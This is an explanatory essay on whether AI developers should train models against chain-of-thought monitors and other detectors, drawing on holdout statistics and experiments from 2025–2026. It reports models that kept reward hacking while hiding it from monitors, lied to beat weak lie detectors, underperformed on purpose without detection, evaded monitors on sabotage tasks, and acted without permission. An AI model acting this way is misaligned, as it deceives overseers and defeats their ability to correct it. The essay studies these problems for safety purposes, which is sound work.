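In 2025 Matt MacDermott gave an example that shows how the first two responses differ. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an essay on which detectors developers should train on, uses it to argue for keeping some out of training. In the example, developers have a list of training ideas, 10% of which produce an aligned model, meaning one that does what they intend. They also have a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. The test is easy to circumvent, because a misaligned model that fails needs only a tiny change to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) to pass while staying misaligned.

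Suppose the developers save the test for the end. If a model fails, they throw it away and train another with a random idea from the list. For every 1,000 models they train this way, they can expect these results:

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 90 | 10 |
| Misaligned | 90 | 810 |

Half of the 180 models that pass are aligned, so passing the test raises the probability that a model is aligned from 10% to 50%. The developers have to train between five and six models, on average, to get one that passes.

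Now suppose they penalise the model during training whenever it would fail the test. Making a misaligned model pass takes a much smaller change than making it aligned, so training will probably do that instead. Nearly every model then passes, and about 10% are aligned, the same share as without the test. MacDermott derives the 50% mathematically but gives the 10% only as the likely result, because nobody can be sure how the penalty would affect training.

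He compares this to trying to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. Alice stops people in the street and asks them to translate a sentence. The first person who can do it probably speaks French. Bob puts up a poster with the sentence on it, saying he is waiting around the corner with the money. The first person to read it looks up the translation, so Bob doesn't learn whether they speak French, even though he asked the same question as Alice.

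The example's assumptions may be too optimistic. If only 1% of ideas work and aligned models are just twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the odds from 1:99 to 2:99, so a model that passes has only a 2% chance of being aligned. MacDermott accepts this but points out that several decent detectors can match one excellent detector if they are independent. Starting from 1%, passing three independent tests of the original quality would raise the probability to 88%. With the weaker tests, it would take seven to exceed 50%.

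A reply to MacDermott objected that he had treated the share of aligned models as fixed. When a model passes a test, the odds that it is aligned are multiplied by the ratio of aligned models' pass rate to misaligned models' pass rate. Training on the test pushes that ratio towards 1, but it may also raise the share of models that are aligned. If it taught models honesty early on and raised that share from 10% to 60%, a passing model would be aligned 60% of the time, which is better than 50% even though the test could no longer distinguish aligned models from misaligned ones. This could well happen, but every model would pass whether the aligned share was 60% or 10%, so the developers would need another detector, kept out of training, to find out whether it had.

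Discarding models is also expensive. A company that can afford only one large training run can't discard five models, and it may care more about making the first one aligned than about measuring it.

### Once only, or several times

In MacDermott's example, a pass on the tenth attempt is as strong evidence as a pass on the first, because the developers know that exactly 10% of their ideas work. Real developers don't know their success rate, and their ideas tend to succeed or fail together. One of his readers thought it quite possible that alignment is easy and many ideas work, but also that it is hard and almost none do. Each failure would then make it more likely that alignment is hard.

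Readers of *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* had already argued about this after Wentworth proposed checking his planner against holdout sensors. One reader thought developers could use the check only once, and Wentworth agreed. If it predicted tampering, they would have to shut the project down, because any redesign based on the result would start to optimise the whole set-up against the holdout. Developers could therefore use the check to detect a failure, but not to fix it.

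Another reader found "once" too strong, especially if the developers respond to a failure by trying a completely different approach. Each failure suggests that tampering is common among their systems, so a later pass is more likely to come from a system that fools the check. But this suspicion grows gradually, so a pass could still be some evidence of honesty for several rounds.

An invented example shows how fast that evidence might weaken. The developers could be in either of two worlds, which they consider equally likely:

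| | Fail the check | Fool the check | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| World 2 | 70% | 20% | 10% |

Out of 100 systems from each world, 85 honest systems and 25 dishonest ones pass the check. A system that passes on the first try therefore has a 77% chance of being honest (85 out of 110).

Suppose instead that the first three systems fail. The chance of this is 0.2³, or 0.8%, in world 1 and 0.7³, or 34.3%, in world 2, so the developers are almost certainly in world 2. If the fourth system passes, the probability that it is honest is

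(0.008 × 0.75 + 0.343 × 0.10) / (0.008 × 0.80 + 0.343 × 0.30) = 37%

| Failures so far | Chance of being in world 2 | Chance that the next system is honest | The same chance after it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 43% | 77% |
| 1 | 78% | 24% | 59% |
| 2 | 92% | 15% | 44% |
| 3 | 98% | 11% | 37% |
| Very many | 100% | 10% | 33% |

In every row, an honest system is about 4.5 times as likely to pass as a dishonest one, so the check itself has hardly changed. A pass after three failures gives less assurance that a system is honest because the developers have learned that most of their systems are dishonest, which they would want to know anyway.

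Leakage, by contrast, damages the check itself. Suppose that after three failures the designers study what the holdout recorded, and their next method happens to avoid whatever exposed the earlier systems. Half of the systems that would have failed now pass, but no more systems are honest than before. A pass now raises the probability of honesty from 11% to only about 18%. If every system that would have failed now passes, a pass leaves the probability at 11%.

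The number of failures matters less than what the designers learn from them. If they find out exactly why the system faked one sensor and left another alone, then adjust the same system, a lot of information about the holdout sensors leaks into the design. Little leaks if they learn only that the system failed and start again with an unrelated method.

The reader who had said "once" conceded that the exact number wasn't special, but still didn't want anyone to plan on repeated use. In this reader's view, a safety team should have a strong argument that its system is safe before it runs the check, and should expect the check never to go off. The reader feared that a team that plans to iterate will probably go on too long and end up with a design that evades the check in a way that is hard to notice, but admitted to having no evidence that this fear was well calibrated. The other reader agreed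 with the caution, and had suggested keeping several layers of holdout data and opening each one only when the earlier layers give enough confidence.

OpenAI faced a decision of this kind in September 2026, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to a *Wall Street Journal* account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was less honest in internal tests than its predecessor about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further and build later models from it, so those models won't be independent draws from a list of ideas. A good score on the same tests will be stronger evidence that a later model is honest if OpenAI has fixed the cause of the dishonesty than if it has only trained away the behaviour that the tests measure.

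### A holdout that answers many questions

For ordinary test sets, statisticians have a way to limit leakage. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues describe a reusable holdout. Developers never see the held-out examples. They send questions, such as "What share of cases does this classifier get right?", to a program that works as follows:

1. It calculates the answer on the training set and on the holdout set.
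2. If the two answers are close, it returns the one from the training set. The developers could have calculated that themselves, so they learn almost nothing about the holdout.
3. If the answers differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout answer with a little random noise added. The threshold is slightly random too.
4. After it has reported a set number of such differences, it stops answering.

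For example, if the threshold is 4 percentage points and a classifier scores 90% on the training set and 89% on the holdout, the developers get the answer "90%". If the holdout score is 70% instead, they get an answer near 70% and use up part of their allowance.

Dwork and colleagues prove that the answers are very likely to be close to the truth for the whole population the examples came from, even if the developers choose each question based on earlier answers. The holdout has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of questions, so developers can use a large one to answer an enormous number, provided that few of them reveal a difference.

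The proof covers averages over many independent examples, so it is of little use to the owner of a vault with one diamond. It also protects against overfitting to particular examples, but not against a model learning to fool the detector. If a model has learned to lie without setting off a lie detector, and its developers use the program to ask how often the detector flags it, the program will accurately report a rate near zero, because the detector would also miss its lies in new conversations. Similarly, the contest programs that print 0 for every large input could still have passed a perfectly reusable set of held-out tests.

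### Written reasoning as a holdout sensor

Many language models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. Developers use a monitor, usually another language model, to search this text for signs of misbehaviour. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* calls this an incredibly powerful safety tool because current models seem unable to do much step-by-step reasoning without writing it down. A plan complicated enough to be dangerous would probably have to appear in the text.

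The chain of thought can serve as a holdout if developers reward the model only for its final answers. Once they penalise suspicious reasoning, the model can increase its reward either by no longer misbehaving or by keeping the misbehaviour out of its chain of thought. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this argument in 2022 about any detector of unaligned thoughts. Mowshowitz later called training on such detectors "the most forbidden technique". He would train only on a model's output, so that developers keep a reliable way of learning how the model produced it.

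The researcher Bronson Schoen emphasizes keeping a detector out of training. A developer who trains on behaviour can still check the chain of thought, and one who trains on the chain of thought can still check the activations. But if she trains on the activations and the bad behaviour disappears, the activations may have become misleading, and she has no deeper signal to check.

Neel Nanda, who studies the internals of AI models, doubts that the boundary should be fixed. All training optimises a model against some imperfect measure of what people want, and he sees no principled reason to allow this for behaviour but forbid it for internals. Some properties may be easier to specify in terms of a model's internals, such as whether it behaved well only because it knew someone was watching. He thinks a developer who spoils one detector still has others, since a more complex probe might work where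 a simple one no longer does.

Schoen and Nanda agree that experiments should settle how much damage training does, but they disagree about what developers should do in the meantime. Schoen expects companies to use any technique that helps performance until somebody proves that it causes concealment, and thinks the burden of proof should be reversed. Nanda is more worried that a taboo will end promising research before anyone knows whether the danger is real.

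How developers train on a detector may matter as much as whether they do. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, a research organisation that makes forecasts about AI, thinks they can reward good reasoning or good results but shouldn't mix the two. Rewarding only results produces plenty of cheating, but he thinks the cheating is then visible in the chain of thought. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* suggests alternatives to penalising cheating. Developers could fix the flaw in the task that allowed it. They could also have a model describe the misbehaviour in general terms, derive a principle from the description and train on the principle. The essay argues that this would teach less concealment than punishing each detected case, but it offers no experimental evidence.

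### What happened when researchers trained on monitors

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* collects several experiments from 2025 and 2026, with mixed results:

| Experiment | Outcome |
|---|---|
| OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks against a monitor that looked for reward hacking in its chain of thought | The model went on cheating, and its reasoning no longer made this obvious |
| Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to put hidden flaws in code, against one monitor | Reasoning helped the model get past the monitor |
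| Anthropic repeated this with two monitors at once, one for the code and one that also read the reasoning | Reasoning no longer improved the model's success rate |
| FAR, a safety research group, trained models with a lie detector that caught under about 70% of lies | The models lied more than 85% of the time |
| FAR used a detector that caught over about 80%, kept the model closer to its honest starting point, or used another training method | The models lied less than 25% of the time |

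FAR also trained models on coding tasks where they could cheat by hard-coding answers. Some learned to hide their cheating from a deception detector, but they stopped cheating when the penalty was heavy enough and there were tight enough limits on how far training could change them.

The OpenAI result is the best-known evidence against training on a chain of thought, but Josh Levy pointed out that the monitor read only the model's reasoning, not its actions. OpenAI's researchers chose this design to study the pressure on the reasoning alone. Levy argued that if the monitor had seen both, doing the task honestly might have been easier than deceiving the monitor. The Anthropic result with two monitors fits his suggestion, though it comes from a different model and task.

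FAR's better result is also less reassuring than it sounds, because a model that lies a fifth of the time would still fit the essay's description of a genuinely honest model. And a developer can't easily tell whether her detector catches 65% of lies or 85%. To measure the rate, she needs lies she already knows about, and lies she has staged may be easier to catch than the ones her model will learn to tell.

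Kaufmann and colleagues looked for a way to predict, before training, whether it will make the chain of thought less informative. They divide the reward into a part that depends on the answer and a part that depends on the chain of thought, and ask whether the two parts conflict. For example, a reward for passing tests by any means conflicts with a penalty for thinking about cheating, but probably not with a reward for clear English. In their experiments, conflicting rewards made the chain of thought less informative and were also hard to optimise.

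In all these experiments, the researchers had other evidence of what the models had really done, but a company that trains its best model on a monitor has only the detectors it kept out of training.

### Whether detectors fail together

Once a developer has trained a model against one detector until it finds no cheating, a held-out detector helps only if it catches cheating that the first one misses. Suppose the held-out detector caught 80% of all cheating before this training. Any cheating that remains is of the kinds the first detector misses, and the held-out detector's catch rate for those kinds may differ from 80%.

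With the prior and false alarm rate from the thermometer example, a clean result from the second detector lowers the probability of cheating from 10% to 2% if the detectors fail independently. If the second detector now catches only 40% of the remaining cheating, a clean result lowers the probability only to 6%. If the detectors share all their blind spots, carry-over is complete and the second detector is worthless, even though it was never used in training.

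Like the cameras and the scale in the vault, detectors are more likely to fail separately if they look at different evidence, such as activations, written reasoning, finished code, or what an agent's work led to over several months. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* suggests also varying the monitoring model and the behaviour it looks for.

Nanda thinks that developers who train against a fixed probe can probably train a fresh one on the finished model and use it as a check. He worries more about retraining the probe every hundred steps or so, because that pushes the model to avoid *any* representation that such a probe could read. Retraining would do more to reduce bad behaviour during training, but might leave developers without a probe that works afterwards.

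Nobody seems to know how strongly the failures of real detectors are correlated. One of the essay's readers proposed measuring this on models with known faults. Researchers would train a model against one of a set of detection methods and record how much less often the model misbehaves. They would then measure how much worse the other methods have become at catching the misbehavior that remains. The second measurement would show how much the detectors fail together, at least for the faults the researchers had planted.

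The essay tentatively favours training on some detectors and says that it may be very important to keep others for evaluation. It also says that, with enough variety, developers could plausibly train on all of them. Training on all of them is hard to recommend on present evidence, because if it failed, the developers would have no held-out detectors to reveal the failure.

### A held-out detector can still get worse

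OpenAI favors holding out the chain of thought. In its 29 September 2026 guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage where a model learns from rewards, it says that automated graders should not be able to see a model's reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

A developer can adopt such a rule and still break it by accident. In some of OpenAI's earlier training runs, graders had accidentally seen the chain of thought. OpenAI investigated and presented evidence that this had not made its models harder to monitor. Redwood Research examined that evidence in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* and mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. Anthropic has made the same kind of mistake repeatedly, according to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*. An overseer who relies on a held-out detector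 therefore has to check that it was kept out of training.

A detector that never influences the reward can still lose power if the model changes for other reasons. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra has lower monitorability than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. The system card calls the decrease "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra is better at controlling its own chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI had previously been reassured by the finding that models had difficulty controlling their reasoning, in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*.

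When researchers pushed Astra to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform in tests without the monitors detecting it, and it sometimes evaded them on sabotage tasks. OpenAI stresses that this evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade detection, and that it found no sign of reasoning concealed inside unrelated text. OpenAI thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

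OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol did. But the number of flags depends on the detection rate as well as on the behaviour. Suppose Sol had misbehaved in 100 tasks and the monitors had caught 80. Half as many flags, 40, could mean that Astra misbehaved in 50 tasks and the monitors still caught 80% of them, or that it misbehaved in 100 and they caught 40%. Astra also stayed within its limits more often in other OpenAI tests, which makes the first explanation more likely to the extent that those tests judge actions without relying on the chain of thought.

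The design of a model can also affect how much of its reasoning people can read. Astra reportedly uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times, so they can do more work before writing each word. The experts in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) feared that other companies would take the technique further, until no human could read a model's reasoning steps. They didn't claim that it had necessarily made Astra harder to monitor. Keeping graders away from the chain of thought wouldn't prevent a change in architecture from making reasoning unreadable.

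Developers therefore have to keep measuring the detection rate. OpenAI has published datasets and code for testing monitorability, and has added results for older models, including o3 and GPT-5, so that others can follow the trend. The company now runs such tests during training as well as before deployment, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). In the thermometer example, this would mean staging some tampering to see whether the second thermometer still shows it.

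Companies could start training models to do well on these tests. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants companies to show adequate safeguards before their models pass certain capability limits, and wants the criteria for the first limit to focus on monitorability. This would give companies a reason to choose training methods that do well on monitorability tests. The resulting models may have reasoning that people can follow, much as the European road test may produce cleaner cars, or they may be easy to monitor only in the situations that the tests cover.

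Tests that the company doesn't control would help tell these apart. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, and one of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind an attempt at subversion. Under the terms given in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team of six will work inside the company for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information from the reports, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable.
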